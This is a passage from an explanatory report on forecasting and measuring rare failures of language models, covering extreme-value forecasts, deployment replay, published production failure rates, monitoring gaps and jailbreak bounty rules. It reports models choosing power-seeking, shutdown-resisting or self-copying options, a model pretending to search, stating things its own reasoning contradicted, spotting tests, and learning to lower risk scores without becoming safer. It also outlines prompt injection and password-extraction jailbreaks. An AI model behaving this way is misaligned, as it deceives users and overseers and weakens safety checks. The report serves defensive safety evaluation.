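- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose failure probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk*, as before, is the chance of at least one failure across all n queries.

Worst-query risk matters most when an attacker can find the best prompt and reuse it. Aggregate risk better fits the case where many people each ask once.

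### Extending a line from the ten riskiest queries

The method relies on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, after turning each failure probability p into a score:

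ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural, and a higher score means a riskier query. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, a Gumbel tail makes the logarithm of S fall along a straight line at high scores:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The *Gumbel-tail method* finds a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest test scores. One query in n scores above

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and the matching failure probability, exp(−exp(−Q(n))), is the forecast of worst-query risk.

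Suppose a tester measures 1,000 queries. The riskiest fails 0.1% of the time, the tenth riskiest fails 0.01% of the time, and the scores of the ten riskiest lie exactly on a line. About 1 in 1,000 queries is at least as risky as the first, and about 1 in 100 is at least as risky as the tenth, which gives a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4.

| Share of queries at least this risky | Score | Failure probability | Source |
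|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 2% | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.29 to the score. The worst of 100,000 new queries should therefore fail about 2% of the time, 20 times as often as the worst test query.

The same line gives the other two quantities. In this example, only about one query in 98 billion would fail more than half the time. At 2 million relevant queries a day, such a query would arrive about once every 135 years. But the riskiest 1% of queries would together cause about 11 incidents a day, and the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries would be above 40%.

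### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models Anthropic had trained them from. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a *log-normal* method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so both ordinary and risky queries affect the forecast.

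| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk: forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency: average error from 1,000 test queries, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk: average error from 1,000 test queries, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail method was clearly more accurate, and less likely to make a model look safer than it was. But a factor of 50 is still a large error for a company deciding what to fix first, because a forecast of one incident a week could mean seven a day in practice.

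Jones and colleagues' forecasts of worst-query risk came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time across all sizes of test and deployment set, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Both figures include hundredfold extrapolations, but 900 is close to the largest test set they used, and larger test sets gave better forecasts. The average error was 2.15 powers of ten when forecasting from 100 queries to 10,000, and 1.2 when forecasting from 1,000 to 90,000.

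If 72% of forecasts were within one power of ten and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 2,500. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average.

The probabilities were tiny partly because most of the experiments measured the chance that the model would write one particular sentence containing a key fact. A computer can calculate this in a single step, without sampling any answers. But a model can reveal the same fact in many other sentences, so this chance can be far below the true failure probability. Angell and colleagues criticise the method for this reason and suggest using their importance-sampling estimates instead.

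Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that sampled whole answers. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times and counted answers that contained a key term, such as the name of an ingredient. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest failure probability in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. When no test query failed more than half the time but a deployment query did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. These results are much better, but the test extrapolated over a shorter range and the failures were easier to observe.

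### Power-seeking and other unwanted actions

A model can also misbehave when nobody is trying to make it. Jones and colleagues tested this with 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions a business gives a model, such as telling it to act as a legal adviser. Under each system prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions, each with two options, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the model's developers want. In one question, the model could analyse a government agency's existing policies or create new ones that would reshape how the agency governs. Creating new policies counted as power-seeking. Other questions tested whether the model would resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere.

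Here, the worst-query risk is the highest probability of choosing the misaligned option under any system prompt. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. When no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the errors were 14 points for Gumbel-tail and 18 for log-normal. The Gumbel-tail method's advantage was therefore smaller in the cases where a company would most need a forecast. The two methods were about equally accurate when the researchers averaged the model's choices over groups of ten questions.

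The results suggest that the method can work for ordinary use as well as for attacks. They don't establish how often a model would seek power in practice, because the option a model chooses in an invented scenario may not predict what it does with real tools and a real task.

### Predicting new queries without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues made a more cautious forecast from their estimates for the reworded questions described earlier, 7,725 queries in all. They used a random 30% of the queries to predict the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

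1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if one test query in 1,000 fails more than 10% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will too. The predictions closely matched the results for the other 70% of queries at several thresholds.

This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. There were only slightly more than twice as many new queries as test queries, and because the split was random, nearly every question had versions in both groups. The results therefore support forecasts for new wordings of known questions, but not for new questions. The formula also cannot predict anything worse than the worst test query. If no test query exceeds τ, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero, however many queries arrive.

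### How ten data points can mislead

The fitted line can be extrapolated beyond the riskiest test query, but it depends heavily on a few measurements. If the riskiest query in the worked example had failed 0.3% of the time instead of 0.1%, with the other nine unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 queries would rise from 2% to 8%. Even if the original line described the whole population perfectly, about one test set in five would contain a query at least that risky. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, averaging over many test sets halved the forecast error for behaviour frequency.

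In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analysed the sources of these errors and found that chance tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test queries as a 1-in-1,000 query, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, it is closer to a 1-in-1,800 query. The line therefore makes very risky queries look more common than they are. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

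The forecast line will be too low if the true curve bends upwards beyond the test data, and too high if the curve flattens out. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for each of the eleven models. At each model's worst size, the median underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 for Google's Gemma 3 1B to a factor of 246 for Gemma 3 27B.

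That is a harsh test, since 44 prompts is less than half of the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used. But larger test sets didn't remove the error. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. In forecasts from 5,000 prompts to 50,000 for five measures, including reply length, the average forecast was too high for four. A company therefore can't correct the method by adding the same safety margin to every forecast.

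### Kinds of query that the test set lacks

The largest forecasting errors may come from queries unlike any in the test set. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Most of the prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password, but about one in 300 ended in a string of characters that a computer had optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the optimised ones, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 60.

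The researchers then widened the mismatch by testing only on the mildest type of prompt and deploying on all the others. The typical error rose to a factor of about 5,000, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. The mild prompts never had more than a 0.7% chance of revealing the password, so no line through their scores could have predicted that optimised prompts would have more than a 50% chance for 25 of the 40 passwords.

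Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that its riskiest responses fall on the line. In the password game, this cut the average squared error by a factor of about 60. They also trained a model on the WildChat prompts while trying to change it as little as possible, and forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of new prompts. They used models with at most 8 billion parameters and trained them only on kinds of query they already had. They warn that a model can learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply.

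Another approach is to search directly for the dangerous kinds of query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces RARETRAP, a method that estimates how likely prompts are to cause a behaviour and identifies where the most severe cases lie. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so outside testers could use it too.

### Forecasting from real traffic

The most direct way to make test queries realistic is to take them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, deletes that model's last reply and has the new model write another. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which OpenAI checks against real conversations after release.

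OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested forecasts of 20 kinds of bad behaviour on about 1.3 million conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The model was forecast to use a web browser as a calculator, while pretending to search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it did so in 35.2.

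Such errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Most of the largest errors remained when Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo replies in its own conversations, where the users' requests were unchanged. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Old public data also worked fairly well. Forecasts from WildChat conversations collected in 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic.

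These errors are far smaller than those in the password game because the simulation forecasts average rates, which depend mostly on common queries that change little from one month to the next. The forecasts in the password game were of the worst-query risk, which can depend on a single unusual query. Even for average rates, the simulation had no clear overall advantage over assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. It was better mainly when the rate changed a lot, beating that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

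Replaying traffic also can't measure the rarest failures. OpenAI says the limit in its experiments was about one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still cause ten incidents a day in a service handling 2 million messages daily. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. A company has to extrapolate the rates of such failures or deliberately search for them.

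### Attackers who adapt and deployments that keep growing

All these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble past ones, but attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt. Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker, described earlier, succeeded about six times as often against Claude Fable 5.1 as the weaker one. A forecast based on the weaker attacker's prompts would have included no data on the stronger attacker's prompts.

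Real deployments also receive far more queries than researchers have used to check the Gumbel-tail method. A service with 2 million relevant queries a day receives 90,000 in about an hour and 730 million in a year. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching billions of queries takes only slightly more extrapolation, because the line uses a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 queries to 730 million covers almost six powers of ten, compared with about two for going from 1,000 to 90,000. Nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far, and generating enough queries to find out would be prohibitively expensive.

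Once the model is in use, data from real queries can replace part of the extrapolation. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probability among incoming queries and updating the forecast as they arrive. After a week, a service with 2 million relevant queries a day could base its forecast on 14 million queries. It would need to extrapolate by a factor of less than 100 to cover the rest of the year, and its operators would notice if users began asking for new things. But data from real use comes too late for a failure so severe that it must not happen even once.

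## Failure rates measured in products already in use

A company that counts the bad replies in a random sample of its users' conversations doesn't have to guess which queries people will send or how they will word them. A few companies publish rates of this kind, and outside researchers have tested live products. The figures are easy to misread because they have different denominators.

### People, messages, conversations and queries

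OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of a crisis. An automated system flags the messages, using definitions that OpenAI reviewed with clinicians. In a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder calculates that these are 1.2 million and 560,000 people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users. The rates per message are lower, at 0.05% for suicidal signs (including less explicit ones) and 0.01% for psychosis or mania. All these figures measure how often users may need a careful answer, regardless of the answer they received.

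*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, also looked at how the model replied. It analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, confirming a user's delusion about a government plot would be rated severe for beliefs. Severe ratings were most common for beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic gives rates of about 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

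For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day. Sharma and colleagues chose that volume as an illustration, so the total is not an estimate for Claude. They also found signs that the user had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that the user regretted following the model's advice in 0.018%. At the same volume, those rates would mean 48,000 and 18,000 conversations a day. They consider these rates lower bounds, because someone who acts on bad advice may never come back to mention it.

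The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. A company that applied the overall average to a relationship-advice app would greatly underestimate its failure rate.

The choice of what to count matters even more for Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above some search results. In May 2024, Google's *AI Overviews* reported a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries for which an overview appeared. In 2026, TechSpot described a test that the AI start-up Oumi ran for The New York Times. Oumi made 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and found that 91% of the overviews were accurate. The 9% error rate is about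 630,000 times Google's figure, but both could be right because Google's figure covers only harmful or obscene content, not factual errors such as a wrong date.

Google's rate can't be converted into a number of people affected because it counts unique queries, so a million people typing the same words count as one query. The rate allows for up to 143 violations per billion unique queries, and each violation could have reached any number of people.

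The Oumi test led to very large estimates of inaccurate answers because Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. TechSpot cites an estimate of more than 57 million an hour, which is what a 10% error rate would give if every search showed an overview. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a total of up to 225 billion a year, or about 26 million an hour, which matches a 9% error rate on half of all searches.

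The true share of searches with an overview may be smaller still. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches and got an overview for 13.7% of them. At that share, a 9% error rate would give about 7 million wrong answers an hour. This total is also only an estimate. Trending searches are not typical of all searches, and overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% of the others. The SimpleQA questions aren't a sample of what people ask Google, so the 9% may not apply to real searches.

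Xu and colleagues also split the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages its overview cited. The pages didn't support 11.0% of the claims. About 4.1% of all claims conflicted with the cited pages, and the retrieved text didn't address the other 7.0%, some of which may still be true. This rate is per claim, while Oumi's is per answer. If a typical overview makes 13 claims and the unsupported ones are spread randomly, about 78% of overviews contain at least one.

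### Multiplying a hard-test failure rate by the number of users

A journalist estimating how many suicidal people get a bad answer from ChatGPT each week might be tempted to combine two numbers from OpenAI's October 2025 post. About 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the new GPT-5 model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying 1.2 million by the remaining 9% gives 108,000 people a week.

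That calculation is wrong. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to draw a bad response, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The units also don't match, because 1.2 million is a number of people and 9% is a share of conversations. One person may send many messages, and each reply could be bad. The tests also check several safety conditions, so a reply that falls short doesn't necessarily endanger anyone.

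The true number could be far lower or higher than 108,000. If 1.2 million people each sent five relevant messages a week, they would get 6,000 bad replies a week if 0.1% of replies were bad, and 300,000 if 5% were.

The journalist needs two different numbers:

bad replies per week = relevant messages per week × share of bad replies in a random sample of those messages

The two numbers are the exposure and the average failure probability in ordinary use, and OpenAI published part of each. For exposure, it reported that about 0.05% of messages are relevant, which has to be multiplied by the week's total messages to get a count. For the failure rate, it gave only the change, an estimated 65% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards.

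The published 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 0.1% to 0.035%. A million messages of all kinds would include about 500 relevant ones. At a failure rate of 3.5%, about 18 of those 500 would get a bad reply. At 0.035%, bad replies would be a hundred times rarer, at about one in every 6 million messages of all kinds.

A developer can also estimate how many bad replies a product gives by counting them in a random sample of all replies, then multiplying the rate by the total number of replies. Williams and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies in real ChatGPT conversations. At that rate, a service that sent 100 million similar replies a day would give such help 3,700 times.

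The two numbers used to calculate a failure rate have to use the same definitions and come from the same traffic. Williams and colleagues found that 32.1 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies encouraged an unhealthy emotional dependence on the model. In an earlier post, OpenAI estimated that 0.03% of messages, or 30 in every 100,000, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Dividing the first number by the second gives an impossible failure rate of 107%. The two reports used different definitions and measured different models' conversations, several months apart.

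### Test results and real rates for the same model

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI has published failure rates from both hard tests and real conversations. The test prompts are real ones that had previously made a model misbehave. These are six of the nine categories that Williams and colleagues compared:

| Type of failure | Failure rate on hard prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
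| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The rate of self-harm failures was about 350 times lower in real use than on the hard prompts. But the real-use rate also counts replies about topics like recipes and homework, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the model handled ordinary conversations about self-harm. If one reply in 1,000 concerned self-harm, 3.7 failures per 100,000 replies would be a failure rate of 3.7% on that topic, which is higher than on the hard prompts. People at risk can therefore face a high probability of failure even when the rate across all traffic is low.

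A company relying on the hard prompts would also have misjudged which failures were most common. GPT-5.4 failed on violence prompts about 2.5 times as often as on sexual ones, but in real use sexual failures were eight times as common as violent ones. GPT-5.4 and the three models before it had no failures on the extremism prompts, yet all four produced some extremist content in real use. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the failure rate on prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero, while the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

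Williams and colleagues tried to convert test results into real rates with the formula

log q = α log x + β

where x is the failure rate on the hard prompts and q is the rate in real use. They fitted α and β separately for each category, using three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, this predicted 4.5 self-harm failures per 100,000 replies, close to the actual 3.7. But it predicted 0.7 for non-violent crime and 0.1 for extremism, which were 16 and 46 times too low. Once a model stops failing a test, the test can no longer show how often it fails elsewhere.

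Models are also less likely to treat real conversations as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. This is probably less of a problem for the hard prompts in the table, since they came from real users.

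Hard tests are still more useful for studying rare failures, because random samples contain so few of them. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 is about 26 bad replies. With so few, sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000. An engineer trying to fix the failure would learn more from a thousand difficult conversations about self-harm than from a million ordinary conversations.

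### Failures that monitoring does not recognise

Companies can't read every conversation, so the measured rates depend on automatic judges, whose false alarms can outnumber the real cases when a problem is rare. Clinicians who rated replies to users in distress for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a failure rate of a few per cent may depend heavily on whose judgement the automatic judge imitates.

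In the Anthropic study, over 95% of the judge's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, so the judge could still have confused "moderate" with "severe". Moderate distortion of beliefs occurred in about 1 in 245 conversations, over five times as often as severe distortion. If the judge wrongly rated one moderate case in ten as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the cases counted as severe. The first filter would cause an undercount, because it discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have reached the judge.

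User complaints are an unreliable measure of these failures. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have acted on a false belief. A company that looked for this failure among its thumbs-down ratings would therefore miss many of the worst cases.

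Human reviewers can't read enough messages to make up for this. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones.

Monitoring is weakest for failures that nobody has defined yet. Williams and colleagues used an automated audit to look for new kinds of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations and found none. They designed the audit to detect any kind that occurred in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies. A new failure just below that limit would happen nearly 2,900 times a day in a service that sends 100 million replies daily. The limit holds only if the audit notices every kind of failure that appears ten or more times in the sample.

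Samples of work done by AI agents can be much smaller. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. By the rule of three, a failure that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur as often as once in every 18,000.

### Harm outside the conversation

Logs record what a model wrote, but usually not what happened next. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot before her death, but not to her parents, therapist or best friend. A judge that labels replies one at a time can't establish whether a different answer would have led her to seek help, and it wouldn't count her death unless someone connected it to her chatbot account.

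Harm can also come from a part of the product that the judge doesn't check. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that ChatGPT did not send parents the warnings it was supposed to send. In such a case, every reply to a teenager could meet the company's standards, and a rate of unsafe replies would not include the failure to warn parents.

Some harm builds up over many replies, none of which looks serious alone. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Sharma and colleagues judged whole conversations, which helps, but they couldn't follow a user from one conversation to the next. Someone who asks for reassurance about the same delusion in 30 short chats might appear in the data as 30 mild cases.

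Traffic data is better evidence of how often a failure occurs than of how severe it is. A month without a reported injury is weak evidence that the answers were harmless.

### What companies choose to publish

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the products. OpenAI says outside evaluators generally can't get data from real use, because conversations are private and companies usually can't share them. Outsiders can test a live product, as Xu and colleagues did with Google, but they can't see which queries people send or how often.

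Companies can therefore choose the figure that looks best. A relative improvement sounds impressive but hides the starting rate, and a rate per unique query leaves out how many people saw the result. OpenAI has since disclosed more, and some of the rates Williams and colleagues published in 2026 are unflattering. In 322 of every 100,000 replies, for example, GPT-5.4 presented something as true that its own reasoning indicated was not.

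Even detailed figures can be hard for outsiders to check. Williams and colleagues found that they had registered the earlier rate of such fabrications, for GPT-5.2, as 74 per 100,000 when it was 267.7, which made their forecasting method look better than it was. They corrected and disclosed the mistake, but a reader without access to the conversations would have had little chance of noticing it.

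A published rate also covers only the traffic the company sampled. The OpenAI figures leave out business customers, users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats. People may prefer a temporary chat for the subjects where a bad answer would do the most harm, so the rate for self-harm could be different there.

Rates also change after publication. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more between weeks under a single model than between models. A company that sets a finding's priority by last month's failure rate should therefore measure the rate again, even if it hasn't changed the model.

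## How current rubrics and bug bounties treat unreliable findings

Once a company knows roughly how often a failure occurs, it still has to decide whether the report deserves a reward, a high severity rating or an urgent repair. Several companies and standards bodies have published rules for this, but these rules differ on whether unreliability should disqualify a finding, lower its score, raise it or make no difference.

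### OpenAI's 50% rule

A *bug bounty* programme pays outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI launched one for AI safety problems on March 25, 2026. Its 50% rule, mentioned earlier, applies to attacks in which planted text can "reliably hijack a victim's agent" and make it leak private data or do something harmful.

The announcement sets no percentage for other kinds of report. A report of some other harmful action by an agent has to "indicate plausible and material harm". Under that wording, a report that an agent deleted a user's files once in every hundred tasks, with no attacker involved, could qualify.

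*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes OpenAI's detailed programme rules as requiring issues to be "consistently reproducible". But under the same rules, OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", as long as the researcher can show that the result is not a "one-off fluke". An attack that empties a victim's inbox 30% of the time fails the 50% rule but might qualify under this exception.

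A researcher can show that a result isn't a fluke by counting how often it occurs in repeated runs. Suppose an attack succeeds in three of 60 runs. If its true success rate were only 1 in 1,000, the chance of three or more successes would be about 1 in 30,000. The researcher has to report all the runs, including the failed ones.

The announcement doesn't specify how many times OpenAI reruns an attack. The table shows how often a finding would pass if at least half the reruns had to succeed.

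| True success rate | Chance of at least 5 successes in 10 runs | Chance of at least 50 successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | under 0.01% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

With ten runs, a finding that works 60% of the time has a one in six chance of being rejected, and one that works 40% of the time has more than a one in three chance of being accepted. A hundred runs make both errors rare, but a finding that works exactly half the time still has close to an even chance of being accepted.

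### The case for a high threshold

A high threshold reduces the number of runs needed to check each report. As calculated earlier, a 95% chance of seeing an attack work takes five runs if it works half the time, 59 if it works 5% of the time and 299 if it works 1% of the time. Checking 1,000 reports a month would therefore take 5,000, 59,000 or 299,000 runs. Each run of an agent takes more work than sending a chatbot a question, because the engineer has to set up an inbox or a website, let the agent finish its task and then check what it did.

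The threshold also filters out flukes. If OpenAI accepted any attack that worked at least once in ten reruns, an attack with a true success rate of 1% would qualify about 10% of the time. If OpenAI required at least five successes in ten, the same attack would qualify about once in 40 million times.

And the word "reliably" describes a real difference in danger when, as discussed earlier, an attacker has only one chance at a chosen victim.

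### What the threshold leaves out

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the 50% requirement "far too high of a burden". It argues that a vulnerability can do substantial damage even if it works in only one scenario, and that a terrorist group trying to develop weapons would need just one successful jailbreak.

The terrorist example is a poor fit for this rule because OpenAI excludes all jailbreaks from the public programme, even those that work every time. The criticism is stronger for attacks the rule covers. If someone emails an attack that works 30% of the time to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, about 300 of them will become victims. With ten reruns, a report of that attack would fail the 50% rule 85% of the time. Even an attack that works 5% of the time would hijack about 50 agents.

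A 50% success rate is also hard to reach against the best-defended models. In the public prompt injection competition described earlier, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Those figures are averages over many different attacks, so the best individual attacks probably did much better. Still, a researcher could find a real weakness in such a model with an attack that succeeds far less than half the time.

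The rule may also encourage researchers to wait too long to report attacks. Someone who has found an attack that works 30% of the time can report it now and probably get nothing, or spend another week making it more dangerous first. Users remain exposed to the original attack during that week.

OpenAI's engineers can still fix a flaw that the programme rejects, since the threshold only determines what the programme accepts. According to the essay, OpenAI had rewarded six vulnerabilities by the time of writing, and the average payout over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. These small payouts don't show that the threshold excludes good reports. The essay's best guess is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust.

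### Bounties for jailbreaks that work on every question

Some companies pay for jailbreaks through separate, private programmes, and they usually ask for a *universal* jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) defines this as a jailbreak that consistently gets past a model's safeguards across a wide variety of harmful requests.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes an OpenAI programme that offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to all five of its biosafety questions. An unreliable technique's chance of meeting that standard depends on whether the tester may retry. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time on each question, independently, it will answer all five in a single pass about once in 3.2 million passes. With up to 100 tries per question, the chance of getting all five answers is about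 97%. A real attacker can retry, so a programme that allowed only one pass would reject a technique that works well in practice.

Anthropic runs a similar programme with rewards of up to $35,000. Google pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products but, according to the essay, excludes hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and jailbreaks that only produce forbidden content. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google excludes these jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

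### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave call "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed that the industry has no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed a shared scale on June 30, when it announced that Fable 5 would return, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale.

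The draft that Anthropic then published, mentioned earlier, is called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and an assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- *Breadth* is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
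- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that only a trusted reporter knows can score zero.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

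Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. A jailbreak that does the same today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. A finding's severity can therefore fall to zero even if the model's behaviour and failure probability stay the same.

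The levels are exponential, so each is "several times more serious than the last". Suppose each is about 4.5 times as serious. Two levels would then differ by a factor of about 20, as do the success rates of a jailbreak that works every time and one that works 5% of the time. An assessor who counted only first tries might therefore rate the second jailbreak two levels lower, even though its user can try 20 times, which may make the two almost equally dangerous in practice.

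None of the four axes measures success rate, but unreliability can still lower the capability gain score if only an expert can tell which outputs work. It could also lower the ease of weaponization score if the attacker has to do more work to get a usable result.

Whether a 5% success rate lowers the score therefore depends on what the model does the other 95% of the time. If it refuses, a short script can detect the refusals and resend the request, so the extra effort is tiny and requires no expertise. If it instead writes 19 plausible but useless attack plans for every good one, an expert has to sort them, and the capability gain is smaller.

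The breadth axis also separates two kinds of inconsistency, like those of models A and B earlier. A technique that works 5% of the time on every task has much greater breadth than one that always works on 5% of tasks and never on the others. Scoring the first higher makes sense when attackers are persistent, because they can retry it on any task until it works.

After adding up the scores, the assessor may raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. The jailbreak, even if it rarely works, may have produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak may have no quick fix. Or it may be much more dangerous when combined with other known jailbreaks.

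This floor prevents a company from calculating a high level and then lowering it because the jailbreak is unreliable. It offers less protection earlier in the process, because the same assessor chooses the four scores. An assessor who wanted a lower level could justify a lower score for capability gain by arguing that the outputs need sorting.

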